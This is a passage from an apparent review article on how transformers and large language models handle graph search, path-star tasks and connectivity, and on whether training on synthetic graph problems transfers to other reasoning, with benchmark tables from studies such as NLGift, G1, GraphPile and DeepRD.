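The number of layers a task needs is a poor guide to how easily a model learns it. With 1,000 examples, the model did far worse on node degree, which needs one layer, than on connectivity. Part of the gap comes from guessing. One of the simpler networks in the study scored 83.8% on connectivity with either amount of data, which is probably the score for always answering "yes". But guessing doesn't explain why triangle counting was by far the hardest task to learn, even though in theory it takes fewer layers than connectivity (about log log *N*, in some cases with extra tokens).

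### Which graphs teach a model to search

Saparov and colleagues found that the training graphs determined whether a model learned to search. They trained three 6-layer models on 883 million examples each, with graphs of up to 41 nodes, and varied only how they generated the graphs.

The first generator, which Saparov and colleagues call naïve, adapts the Erdős–Rényi model. It puts the nodes in a line and gives each one between one and four random parents further to the left. As in NLGraph's random graphs, two nodes are rarely far apart. Most questions have a lookahead of 1 or 2, longer lookaheads become rapidly rarer, and the researchers call those above 6 "astronomically unlikely". A model trained on these graphs did poorly even at a lookahead of 5, which occasionally appeared in its training data. Checking the nodes one or two steps away was enough to answer nearly every training question,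 so training rarely rewarded a deeper search.

The second generator makes star-shaped graphs, in which several arms lead out from the start and one of them ends at the goal. The model trained on these graphs did reasonably well on deep questions but less well on the naïve graphs.

The third generator makes every lookahead equally common. It combines a path of the chosen length with decoy branches, as does DeepRD's generator, which was adapted from it. A graph with only these parts would still allow shortcuts, because the start would be the only node without an incoming edge and every other node would have exactly one. The generator therefore adds extra nodes with several links and a chain leading into the start. The model trained on these balanced graphs was almost perfect on all three kinds of graph.

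### Larger graphs, larger models and written steps

Even with balanced training graphs, success became rare as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained 8-layer models 14 times for each maximum graph size, using different random starting values and 236 million examples per run. The share of runs that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training questions fell almost to zero for the largest graphs. Too few layers can't explain these failures, since 8 layers are enough for far longer paths if the sets double each time.

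More parameters didn't solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models were quicker to reach a mediocre solution, where training tends to stall, but their size had no clear relation to how long they then took to find the real solution. Saparov and colleagues saw the same with a design closer to that of current language models, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones.

Researchers also tested whether writing out the search helps. In one version, the model read the graph and the list of nodes visited so far in a depth-first search, and had to name the next node. This needs far fewer layers, and a 3-layer model learned it at every graph size they tried, but learning still became harder as graphs grew. On 35-node graphs, larger models needed fewer examples but no less computation, because they used more computation on each example.

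In another version, the model first chose a visited node that still had an unvisited neighbour, and then named that neighbour. On large graphs, models did the first step well but the second poorly. This poor performance is surprising, because the second step only requires looking through the edge list and checking which nodes have been visited. The failure also resembles the most common mistake in DeepSeek-R1's failed searches, which was overlooking an edge.

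Saparov and colleagues conclude that transformers will not learn to search robustly through standard training and greater size alone, though they allow that much larger models might behave differently. They suggest training on easier examples first. Qwen3-0.6B later learned lookaheads of up to 256 when its trainers raised the depth gradually, which supports that suggestion.

### Grids and disconnected chains

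A model can also learn a graph's connections from its training data, without seeing an edge list in a prompt. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025), each model learns a single graph. Every training example is a pair of nodes labeled "Y" or "N" for whether a path leads from the first to the second, and the test uses pairs the model hasn't seen. This is like learning from separate texts that A causes B and that B causes C, and then having to infer that A causes C.

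The models had 4 layers, and each node's learned vector had between 32 and 1,024 numbers. On a two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes, where edges run only right or up, they became almost perfect, and larger models did better. On ten separate chains of 10 nodes each, accuracy on new pairs stayed at about 80%, and larger models did no better. With 50 nodes in ten chains, it was about 60%. Even these scores overstate what the models learned, because always answering "no" would score between 67% and 83%, depending on how one reads the description of the test set.

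Roy and Saparov attribute the difference between grids and chains to how easily a model can place the nodes in a space with few dimensions. In a grid, each node has two coordinates, and a path leads from one node to another exactly when neither coordinate decreases. There is a path from (1, 2) to (3, 2), but none from (1, 2) to (3, 1). A model that learns the coordinates can tell whether a path exists by comparing them. For two chains, A→B→C and D→E→F, no single number per node works this way, and Roy and Saparov take this to be why chains are hard.

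Two numbers per node are enough to represent the separate chains A→B→C and D→E→F. A, B and C can have the coordinates (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), and D, E and F can have (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 3). Both coordinates rise along each chain, but going from a node in one chain to a node in the other always raises one coordinate and lowers the other. The same method works for any number of chains, so they need no more dimensions than the grid does.

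The amount of evidence about each node may matter more. In a 10-by-10 grid, a path exists for 2,925 of the 9,900 ordered pairs, or 30%. In ten chains of 10 nodes, a path exists for 450, or 5%. Roy and Saparov's other results fit this explanation. With 100 nodes in one or five chains, accuracy was close to 100%. With ten chains, it also approached 100% once the graph had at least 200 nodes, which made each chain longer. Roy and Saparov also attribute that improvement to the extra training pairs.

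This task is more a test of whether a language model can combine facts that appeared separately in its training data than of whether it can read a graph in a prompt.

### The path-star problem

Training can also teach a model to copy instead of search when copying is enough to predict most of the answer. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) showed this with a deliberately simple graph, the path-star, in which several arms lead out from a start node and never meet. The model reads the edges in random order, then the start and the goal, which is the end of one arm. It has to write out that arm. If the arms are 0→5→3→8 and 0→2→7→4 and the goal is 8, the answer is 0, 5, 3, 8.

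In standard training, a model learns to predict each token of the correct answer from all the tokens before it. Suppose the correct path goes from the start node to 5, then 3, then 8. When the model has to predict the 3, its input already includes the 5, so it can find the edge that starts at 5 and copy the node at the other end. It can predict the 8 the same way. Only the 5 requires a search, because two edges leave the start node.

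Copying is easy to learn, and once the model has learned it, only the first step is left to learn from. To get that step right, the model has to trace the arm back from 8 to 3 and from 3 to 5. Tracing only part of the way is no more accurate than guessing, so training doesn't reward partial progress. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues.

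They trained GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 200,000 examples for each shape of graph. The table compares standard training with two alternatives. One hides the answer tokens from the model's input during training so the model can't copy from them, and the other has the model write the path backwards from the goal.

| Arms | Nodes per arm, with start | Chance | Standard | Answer hidden | Backwards |
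|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With standard training, the model picked an arm of the graph at random. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave it a random first node, it followed that arm to the end in more than 99% of cases, except on graphs with 20 arms, whether or not the arm led to the goal. Writing the path backwards from the goal is easy because only one edge leads into each node. Hiding the answer during training worked on some graphs and failed completely on others, and it rarely worked for smaller models.

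A model trained to predict only the first node also stayed at chance, so the search is hard to learn from the first step alone, even without copying. Copying interferes indirectly, because a model that predicts the later nodes by copying gets no feedback from them that would help it learn to search. Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, failed in the same way, which suggests that the training method is the cause.

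Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem affects other writing in which an early part depends on a later one, such as a story whose opening has to prepare for its ending. They didn't test this, and they note that they have no formal proof and no results for very large models.

### Replies and remedies

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) repeated the experiment with a small model. None of the 11 runs succeeded for any number of arms from two to five. But every run succeeded when the edges of each arm stayed together in order and the question came before the graph, so the shuffled edge list is part of the difficulty. With shuffled edges, a transformer in which each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones learned the task in 91% to 100% of runs, but only after Frydenlund enlarged the model and trained it on the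 same graph with different goals.

The same paper proves that an ordinary language-model transformer can represent a solution, although none that Frydenlund trained on shuffled edges found one. A few months later, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) reported small changes that let such models learn the task. One is to hide some of the answer tokens during training. If the 5 is missing from the input, the model has to find the 3 by going one step back from the goal, which helps it learn to go two steps back to the 5. Another is to train the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the answer by their order.

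These methods worked on small stars but did worse as the arms became longer or more numerous. Frydenlund also attributes the success of Saparov and colleagues' star-trained model to small differences in the task that let it learn the search in parts. For example, their stars varied in size, so training on short arms may have prepared the model for longer ones.

Other remedies train the model to predict several future tokens at once, though it still writes one token at a time in use. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on star graphs with two arms of five nodes. Predicting one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples, while standard training stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data.

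Huang and colleagues also tested whether predicting several tokens helps only by preventing copying. They used trees in which every node along the path branches, so the previous node doesn't determine the next one. Standard training improved with more data on these trees, but predicting several tokens still worked better in most settings. They also proved that, for a simplified two-layer transformer and the smallest possible star, their method leads to a backward search in which the first layer finds the goal and the second finds the node before it.

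Results on larger stars are mixed. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), two versions of multi-token prediction failed on stars with five arms of length five, and only a method that predicts the order of upcoming tokens solved the task perfectly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had the model predict its own next internal state instead. This method worked on every star tested, while multi-token prediction and two related methods did not. Small models can therefore learn the path-star task in several ways, but the simplest remedies may not work on larger stars.

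### How much of this applies to large models?

Rameshkumar and colleagues built DeepRD partly to test whether large language models fail on deep searches as small transformers do. Their accuracy did collapse at large lookaheads, but that doesn't show that the cause is the same. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini managed lookaheads of around 100, five times the maximum that fit into the small models' input, by writing out long searches. They are therefore probably not limited by how far ahead they can search in one pass through their layers.

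The small-model results apply more directly to a large model that answers without writing out any reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered this way when it failed on items only two or three steps apart. A model of its size has more than enough layers to search that far, so the failure again suggests a gap in what it learned. However, it tended to answer "no", which makes it hard to tell how far it searched.

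We can probably infer little about reasoning models from the path-star result. They can trace the arm back from the goal before answering, which turns the problem into the backward version that even small models learn easily. Some developers also no longer train models only to predict the next token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, learned to predict more than one token ahead.

Looking inside a large model would be the most direct test, but the method that revealed the merging of sets requires too much computation. The number of passes it needs grows with the number of layers and the square of the prompt length. For a 6-layer model and a 128-token prompt, it already needs about 100,000 passes per graph for each input feature the researchers vary. Saparov and colleagues used it only on small models, so it is still unknown whether a large model merges sets of reachable nodes when it reads a graph.

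## Does training on synthetic graphs teach skills that transfer?

Training a language model on synthetic graph problems greatly improves its scores on similar problems, and part of the gain carries over to kinds of graph problems it wasn't trained on. Transfer to everyday tasks, such as putting the steps of a chore in order, is much weaker. Some studies also report gains in mathematics, logic or code, but they don't show that the graphs caused them.

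An algorithm such as breadth-first search works on any graph, regardless of its size or node names. A model that learned such an algorithm in training should therefore do about as well when the tester renames the nodes or generates the graphs differently. If its score drops sharply, the original score probably reflected patterns in the training data more than a general method. For example, small transformers trained on shallow random graphs did poorly on deeper searches. A drop isn't proof, though, because training can also make a model worse at following an unfamiliar answer format.

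### NLGift: changing one thing at a time

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?*, introduced NLGift, a benchmark of 37,000 problems. They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on one kind of problem and tested them on another. Five things could change between training and testing:

- the wording, such as an edge list or a friendship story
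- the numbers on the edges, such as small whole numbers or decimals
- the structure of the graph, including its size and its generator
- the task, which was connectivity, shortest path, topological sort or maximum flow
- the whole setting, from synthetic graphs to real-world problems

The models were GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, both now old, and most of the training sets had only 500 examples. Zhang and colleagues set two standards for success. The lower one is a statistically significant gain over the untuned model. The higher one compares that gain with the gain from training directly on the kind of problem in the test:

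share recovered = (score after training on the other kind − untuned score) / (score after training on the same kind − untuned score)

The higher standard requires a share of at least 0.8. For changes in wording, numbers and structure, the models met the lower standard 75% of the time and the higher one 35% of the time.

Some changes of wording eliminated the gain. Llama-2 scored about 52% on connectivity before tuning, which is close to chance. After training on edge lists, it scored 67% on edge lists and 66% on per-node lists, but still 52% on friendship stories.

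Transfer between ER and BA graphs was better. The last column of this table applies the formula to the published scores.

| Model and task | Training → test | Untuned | Trained on the other generator | Trained on the same generator | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, shortest path | ER → BA | 38.4 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 0.94 |
| | BA → ER | 42.8 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5, topological sort | ER → BA | 25.6 | 77.6 | 92.8 | 0.77 |
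| | BA → ER | 27.0 | 53.0 | 84.4 | 0.45 |
| Llama-2, shortest path | ER → BA | 4.0 | 34.0 | 39.0 | 0.86 |
| | BA → ER | 5.4 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 0.98 |
| Llama-2, topological sort | ER → BA | 6.2 | 49.6 | 71.8 | 0.66 |
| | BA → ER | 14.8 | 56.4 | 65.6 | 0.82 |

Most of the gain remained when the graph generator changed, especially for shortest paths. This is a fairly easy test of transfer, since Erdős–Rényi and Barabási–Albert graphs with about two dozen nodes can look very similar.

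Graph size mattered more. After training on graphs of 3 to 10 nodes, GPT-3.5 achieved only about half of the possible gain in finding shortest paths on graphs of 11 to 25 nodes. Training on the larger graphs worked slightly better for small graphs than training on small graphs did (85.4% compared with 83.4%).

Changing the task was harder still. In this table of GPT-3.5's scores, each row is a different training task.

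| Trained on | Connectivity | Topological sort | Shortest path | Maximum flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.8 | 27.0 | 42.0 | 11.8 |
| Connectivity | 96.4 | 36.8 | 51.2 | 14.2 |
| Topological sort | 89.0 | 84.4 | 38.0 | 13.6 |
| Shortest path | 80.4 | 32.8 | 62.0 | 13.0 |
| Maximum flow | 83.0 | 48.4 | 39.6 | 26.2 |

Training on shortest paths raised the connectivity score by only 6.6 points, although finding a path between two nodes proves that they are connected. Across both models, 8 of the 24 combinations of different tasks met the lower standard and none met the higher one. In 9 combinations, training on one task lowered the score on the other.

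### From graphs to everyday problems

Ordinary programs already solve shortest-path problems perfectly, so there is little reason to train a language model for that alone. Zhang and colleagues argue that training should aim to improve real-world tasks with a hidden graph structure. They chose two data sets of questions that require linking several facts (StrategyQA and Knowledge Crosswords) and two that combine common sense with structure (ExplaGraphs and Proscript). In Proscript, the model must put everyday steps in order, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk, which resembles a topological sort.

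The experiments covered 16 combinations of two models, four data sets and two mixtures of training tasks. Tuning produced a significant gain in 1 combination (6%) and a loss in 11 (69%). On Proscript, scores fell by 12.5% on average.

The training method may have been part of the problem. The models learned to imitate solutions written to a fixed template, and imitation can teach the template better than the method behind it. *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, tried other methods, including reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts and a program rewards the good ones. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 2 for inventing an edge or weight. One version of the reward also checked the intermediate steps.

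Qwen2.5-7B's average on synthetic connectivity and shortest-path tasks rose from 36.0% to 96.7% after supervised tuning followed by reinforcement learning that checked the model's steps. Results on real-world tasks were mixed, as these scores for Llama-3.1-8B show. For these scores, the reward depended on the answer and its format, without checks on the steps.

| Task | Untuned | Supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning | Both |
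|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 72.2 | 62.4 | 69.5 | 65.5 |
| Knowledge Crosswords | 50.8 | 29.6 | 50.6 | 31.3 |
| WikiDYK, reliability | 7.7 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 14.7 |
| WikiDYK, factual | 29.7 | 19.5 | 59.3 | 36.0 |
| ExplaGraphs | 83.2 | 74.0 | 84.8 | 65.7 |
| Proscript | 55.4 | 46.0 | 25.8 | 40.4 |
| Blocksworld, planning | 7.4 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| Blocksworld, verification | 56.2 | 66.0 | 70.4 | 69.0 |
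| Mean | 45.3 | 40.5 | 46.7 | 43.6 |

Zhang and colleagues report a significant gain on five of the eight tasks for at least one version of the training. They also report an average increase of 36.7% for the model in the last column, but its mean accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. The 36.7% is an average of relative changes, so Blocksworld planning's rise from 7.4% to 26.2% counts as a 254% increase and outweighs the losses on other tasks.

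The researchers trained 16 models with reinforcement learning or a related method, which teaches a model to prefer better replies, and tested 12 of them on the real-world tasks. Mean accuracy rose in only three of the 12, by at most 1.4 points, and all three had been trained without supervised tuning.

The benefits were clearest in Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging blocks. Solving it is close to searching a graph, since each arrangement can be a node and each legal move an edge.

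### How G1 learned from its own attempts

G1 is the most successful attempt to train a general graph solver. Guo and colleagues trained it on their data set Erdős, which covers 50 tasks and has 100,000 training questions, 2,000 per task, and 5,000 test questions. They sampled the graphs from real networks using random walks that sometimes jumped back to the start.

Qwen2.5-32B first wrote solutions to a range of problems, and a smaller Qwen model was trained to imitate about 4,500 of the correct ones. The smaller model was then trained further with reinforcement learning. An exact answer earned a reward of 1, and a partly correct set of nodes earned its Jaccard index with the correct set. For problems with several solutions, a program checked the answer.

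The model wrote several replies to each question, and the training method compared them with one another. If reply *i* has reward *r*_*i*, its advantage is

*A*_*i* = (*r*_*i* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of four replies are right. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right reply has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Training makes the right replies more likely and the wrong ones less likely, while a penalty limits how far the model moves from where it started. If all four replies are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, which is why the first stage helps most on the hardest tasks.

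The table compares G1-7B's results on Erdős with those of the model it was trained from and two versions that had only supervised training. One of those two versions was trained to give final answers without any working.

| Difficulty | Qwen2.5-7B | Trained on answers only | Trained on worked solutions | G1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 57.4 | 73.6 | 72.6 | 95.1 |
| Medium | 42.6 | 75.9 | 75.7 | 88.9 |
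| Hard | 18.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 | 50.4 |
| Challenging | 3.3 | 10.7 | 11.0 | 23.6 |
| Average | 32.1 | 51.8 | 51.3 | 66.2 |

G1-7B's average was slightly above the 64.9% of OpenAI's o3-mini. The model trained only on final answers gained almost 20 points without writing any steps, which suggests that many Erdős questions have patterns that lead to the answer without a full search. G1 relied on such patterns too, since renumbering the nodes lowered its scores more than it lowered the untuned Qwen model's.

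Guo and colleagues tested transfer within Erdős by limiting reinforcement learning to hard and challenging tasks. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on easy tasks and 70.6% on medium ones, compared with 45.7% and 30.2% for the original Qwen model. But the version trained on worked solutions had already scored 65.6% and 67.6%. If reinforcement learning started from that version, as it did for the standard G1-3B, it added only 3 to 4 points.

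### Other graph benchmarks

G1 also improved on tests from other developers. On the GraphWiz benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 57.1%, compared with 44.7% for Qwen. On GraphArena, which names its nodes after people and other real things, the score rose from 28.8% to 41.1%. Some of the GraphArena gain is transfer to a new format more than to a new task, because GraphArena overlaps with Erdős. Both include the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through every node.

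This transfer is still much better than that of some earlier models. A GraphWiz model tuned on worked solutions scored 49.6% on its own benchmark, but only 7.7% on Erdős and 0.9% on GraphArena. Scores that low suggest it often failed to give a usable answer.

In a similar comparison in GraphGym, Wang and colleagues tested a GraphWiz model against its base, Llama-2-7B. The GraphWiz model did better than its base on classical graph tasks but not on graph problems from the programming site LeetCode. On questions that combine several tasks, it did better only with 10-node graphs, whose prompts were closest in length to its training data. GCoder, a Llama-3-8B model trained to solve graph problems by writing code, did worse than its base at every graph size, although its training had included similar tasks. The comparison didn't include G1, so it is better evidence about older tuned models than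 about reinforcement learning on a broad mixture of tasks.

### Twelve spectral tasks

Herbst and colleagues tested G1 on spectral tasks, a less familiar kind of problem, using graphs from the Erdős test set. These tasks involve the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph. A number λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix *L* if *Lx* = λ*x* for some list of numbers *x*, not all zero.

One of the tasks is to find the algebraic connectivity, which measures how well a graph holds together. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix called the Laplacian. In the normalized version that G1 used, the diagonal entries are 1 and each edge between nodes *i* and *j* gives the entry −1/√(*d*_*i* · *d*_*j*), where *d* is a node's degree. For three nodes in a line, the matrix is

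```
 1     −0.71   0
−0.71   1     −0.71
 0     −0.71   1
```

Multiplying this by the list (1, 0, −1) gives (1, 0, −1) again, so 1 is an eigenvalue. The other two are 0 and 2, so the algebraic connectivity is 1. For a triangle it is 1.5. Every separate piece of a graph adds an eigenvalue of 0, so a graph with two or more pieces has an algebraic connectivity of 0.

In one example, G1-7B received a graph with 25 nodes and only 19 edges. Connecting 25 nodes takes at least 24 edges, so the graph was disconnected and the correct answer was 0. G1 identified the graph as disconnected and predicted a value close to 0, but then answered 0.2 without calculating it. In another example, with five nodes, it built the whole matrix but gave one node a degree of 1 instead of 2. It answered 0.267, but the correct value is about 0.85.

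The table shows average error on a scale where 0 is perfect and 100 is the worst possible score.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.0 | 53.9 | 56.6 |
| G1-3B | 30.3 | 55.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.7 | 50.1 | 51.3 |
| G1-7B | 20.8 | 49.6 | 40.0 |

By this measure, G1-7B beat Qwen on 7 of the 12 tasks. One of those seven, counting a graph's separate pieces, is also an Erdős task, so G1-7B beat Qwen on 6 of the 11 new tasks. On half of the 12 tasks, G1-7B did no better than always giving the average answer.

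These results are evidence against broad transfer, but the tasks also require a lot of arithmetic. Finding the eigenvalues of a 25-by-25 matrix is very hard for a small model without a calculator, even if it represents the graph correctly.

### Mathematics, logic and code

After graph training, the larger G1 model did slightly better than Qwen on general tests, while the smaller one did slightly worse. These tests included GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH (harder mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects).

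| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.0 | 62.2 | 38.5 |
| Trained on worked graph solutions | 75.4 | 56.0 | 34.9 |
| G1-3B | 79.3 | 61.8 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.3 | 69.8 | 45.8 |
| Trained on worked graph solutions | 83.9 | 65.8 | 44.8 |
| G1-7B | 87.5 | 71.8 | 48.6 |

Supervised training lowered every score, and reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the loss. The 2-point gain on MATH could easily be due to chance. The scores are multiples of 0.2%, so the test probably used only 500 questions.

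The MMLU-Pro gain is less likely to be chance, but graph skills may not explain it. Guo and colleagues report that G1-7B's score in economics rose from 46.9% to 68.8%. Practice on graphs is very unlikely to have taught it that much economics. More likely, the model became better at working through questions or giving answers in the expected form. Reinforcement learning on other subjects might have had the same effect, but the comparison includes no Qwen model trained that way.

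*Improving LLMs' Generalized Reasoning Abilities by Graph Problems* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used far more data. Its collection, GraphPile, contains 10.9 billion tokens on 23 graph tasks, with Erdős–Rényi random graphs and real ones of 6 to 40 nodes. It includes worked solutions, programs, and traces of each step an algorithm takes. The table shows average scores by subject before and after training on GraphPile.

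| Subject (number of tests) | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (11) | 39.0 → 41.8 | 48.9 → 53.8 | 52.9 → 56.6 |
| Logic (3) | 4.7 → 9.0 | 19.3 → 36.2 | 27.7 → 45.3 |
| Common sense (2) | 43.3 → 45.0 | 57.3 → 61.3 | 53.8 → 61.6 |
| Code (2) | 8.6 → 19.6 | 3.1 → 28.4 | 2.5 → 9.1 |
| Linking facts (2) | 24.3 → 34.6 | 25.2 → 29.1 | 41.8 → 46.7 |
| Graphs (2) | 25.7 → 58.8 | 19.9 → 60.4 | 17.5 → 63.6 |

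Every average rose, although some individual scores fell. Both Llama models did worse on TabMWP, a test of math problems that involve tables, and Zhang and colleagues mention declines in translation and summarization.

The gain in code is partly transfer between similar tasks. Most of it came from CLRS, which tests whether a model can carry out standard algorithms such as insertion sort, and training on GraphPile's traces exercises a similar skill. When the researchers left the traces out of Gemma's training, its average code score fell from 19.9% to 9.7%.

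These results compare each model with itself before the extra training, not with a copy trained on 10.9 billion tokens of mathematics, programs or ordinary text. GPT-4o also rewrote the solution steps in natural language, so the models learned from a stronger model's explanations as well as from graphs.

In a fairer comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained each model, with and without GraphPile training, on GSM8K's practice problems. Llama-3.1's advantage from GraphPile shrank from 11.6 points to 1.3, which suggests that a little direct practice could replace most of what it had gained from graphs. But Llama-3 kept an advantage of 9.7 points, and Gemma's grew from 9.9 to 23.6.

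In *NPG-Muse*, an overlapping team (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three much harder problems, for which no fast exact algorithm is known: the travelling salesman problem, finding the largest clique, and finding the smallest number of edits that turn one graph into another. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters first learned to imitate 9,000 correct solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, averaging more than 11,000 tokens each. Reinforcement learning then rewarded good answers and penalized repetition. An optimal route earned 2 points, and one 25% longer earned 0.32.

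Wang and colleagues report gains in mathematics, code and logic, and conclude that hard graph problems are a good source of training data for long reasoning. On those subjects, they compare the trained models with their untuned versions and with larger models from the same families. The gains could therefore come from imitating QwQ-32B, which was already good at long reasoning, rather than from the graph problems themselves. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a second copy of each untuned model on 9,000 equally long QwQ-32B solutions to problems without graphs.

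## What do the scores say about reasoning in general?

A high or low score on graph problems is weak evidence about general reasoning. AI systems proved famous conjectures in 2026, while a model with a nearly perfect score in olympiad mathematics still made mistakes when searching a very large graph. A high score can also come from a method that is useless for anything else. The tests are better evidence of the narrower skill of carrying out many dependent steps correctly without the help of a program.

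### What each conclusion takes for granted

In 2025, Rameshkumar and colleagues gave one version of the argument from failure. If reasoning models can't cope with more complex reasoning tasks, they wrote, the models are unlikely to succeed in demanding applications such as automated research. To get from failure on large graphs to a general inability to reason, the argument needs four assumptions:

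- The failure comes from the reasoning, and not from a limit on the length of the reply or a misread edge list.
- Other kinds of reasoning use the same ability as graph problems.
- The problems people care about need as many steps as the graphs on which models fail.
- Models have to solve those problems under the same conditions, without writing a program.

Low or high scores on graph problems are evidence about general reasoning only if those problems draw on an ability that other reasoning tasks share. Inferring general ability from high scores also assumes that the test was hard and left no room for guessing or shortcuts. Several older tests don't meet those conditions. Always answering "yes" to GraphQA's cycle questions scored 82%, and most of NLGraph's hard connectivity questions took only a step or two of search.

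Even a system that scores well without shortcuts may not do well at anything else. NetworkX finds shortest paths perfectly but can only process graphs. In GraphGym, Wang and colleagues trained graph neural networks separately on each of 70 tasks. The networks averaged 45.5%, compared with 39.3% for language models working from text without code, but this doesn't show that the networks are better at reasoning in general.

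### The dispute over puzzles

In 2025, researchers had already argued about output limits in puzzle tests. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models four puzzles and made each one harder until the models failed. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. If each move takes ten tokens, the solution for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens.

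Lawsen replied that the models may have failed because they couldn't write such long answers, rather than because they couldn't reason. Rameshkumar and colleagues, who designed DeepRD partly in response to this dispute, add that reasoning models can write programs that solve the puzzles.

Graph search is a better test in this respect, because the work grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. A path of 800 edges takes a few thousand tokens to write out. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their output limits on DeepRD, so those limits don't explain why their accuracy collapsed.

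A weaker version of Lawsen's objection still holds, because finding a path takes much more text than stating it. With 16 branches and a lookahead of 200, a DeepRD graph has at least 3,200 edges. Listing each edge once during a search, at ten tokens per edge, would take 32,000 tokens. A model that has learned to keep its replies shorter than that might stop searching early without reaching its token limit.

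### Is a proof a path through a graph?

The case for a shared ability is strongest for simple deduction, where a proof and a path can be the same thing. In DeepRD's proof version, the small graph used earlier to explain lookahead, with start node 5 and goal node 6, becomes a problem about someone called Fae:

| Edge | Rule |
|---|---|
| 5→4 | Anyone who is inesam is appddi |
| 5→3 | Anyone who is inesam is imuack |
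| 4→1 | Anyone who is appddi is moeodf |
| 2→3 | Anyone who is cetgu is imuack |
| 3→6 | Anyone who is imuack is detmi |

Given that Fae is inesam, the model has to prove that Fae is detmi. The right next step is to infer that Fae is imuack, just as the right first move in the graph is to go to node 3.

Most mathematical proofs don't fit this pattern. Every rule in the table has a single condition, while a typical step in mathematics combines several. For example, you need both "*n* is even" and "*n* is prime" to conclude that *n* is 2. A proof made of such steps is a network of statements that support one another rather than a single path.

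DeepRD also lists every rule the model may use. Nobody can write such a list for mathematics. Rameshkumar and colleagues give the example that from *x* = *y* a prover may conclude *xz* = *yz* for any *z*, so a single statement can have infinitely many next steps. A mathematician has to judge which steps look promising, but DeepRD deliberately uses made-up words to prevent that judgement. Mathematicians can also shorten a chain of reasoning by citing a result that has already been proved. So a model could be poor at exhaustive search and good at finding proofs, or the other way round.

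### How deep are real problems?

Rameshkumar and colleagues also measured how deep real graphs are. They used ConceptNet (which links everyday concepts), a large graph of Wikidata facts, a citation network, and 24 smaller data sets that include computer code and biomedical interactions. For each graph, they computed the lookahead between pairs of nodes, sampling the starting nodes when there were too many.

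In the Wikidata graph and in the 24 smaller data sets combined, about 99% of pairs need a lookahead of no more than 100, which is about where the reasoning models began to fail on DeepRD's graph questions. Three quarters of nodes had at most about seven outgoing edges, but some had thousands, far more than the 16 branches in DeepRD's hardest questions. Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that the models can handle most real cases but not the long tail of harder ones.

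Long proofs are common in NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs. Half have more than about 16 lines, and a quarter have more than about 32. The DeepRD paper treats the number of lines in a proof as the counterpart of lookahead. Accuracy on DeepRD's proof questions collapsed at lookaheads of about 16 to 32, so if lines and lookahead are comparable, between a quarter and a half of the proofs in NaturalProofs are too long for the models.

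That comparison is doubtful, however, because the number of lines in a finished proof doesn't show how far a model must search before it can choose its first step, which is what lookahead measures. For example, a 40-line proof may contain only one difficult idea, with the other 39 lines being routine.

Random pairs of nodes also poorly represent the questions people ask. Rameshkumar and colleagues mention a question about how many asteroids were found between one of Jupiter's Trojan asteroids and 4239 Goodman, which takes 177 steps in a Wikidata graph. The path presumably runs from each asteroid to the next in the catalogue, so subtracting one catalogue number from the other would give much the same answer in a single step.

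The finding that most pairs are in range also assumes that someone has already extracted the relevant part of the graph, because a citation network with tens of millions of papers doesn't fit into a prompt.

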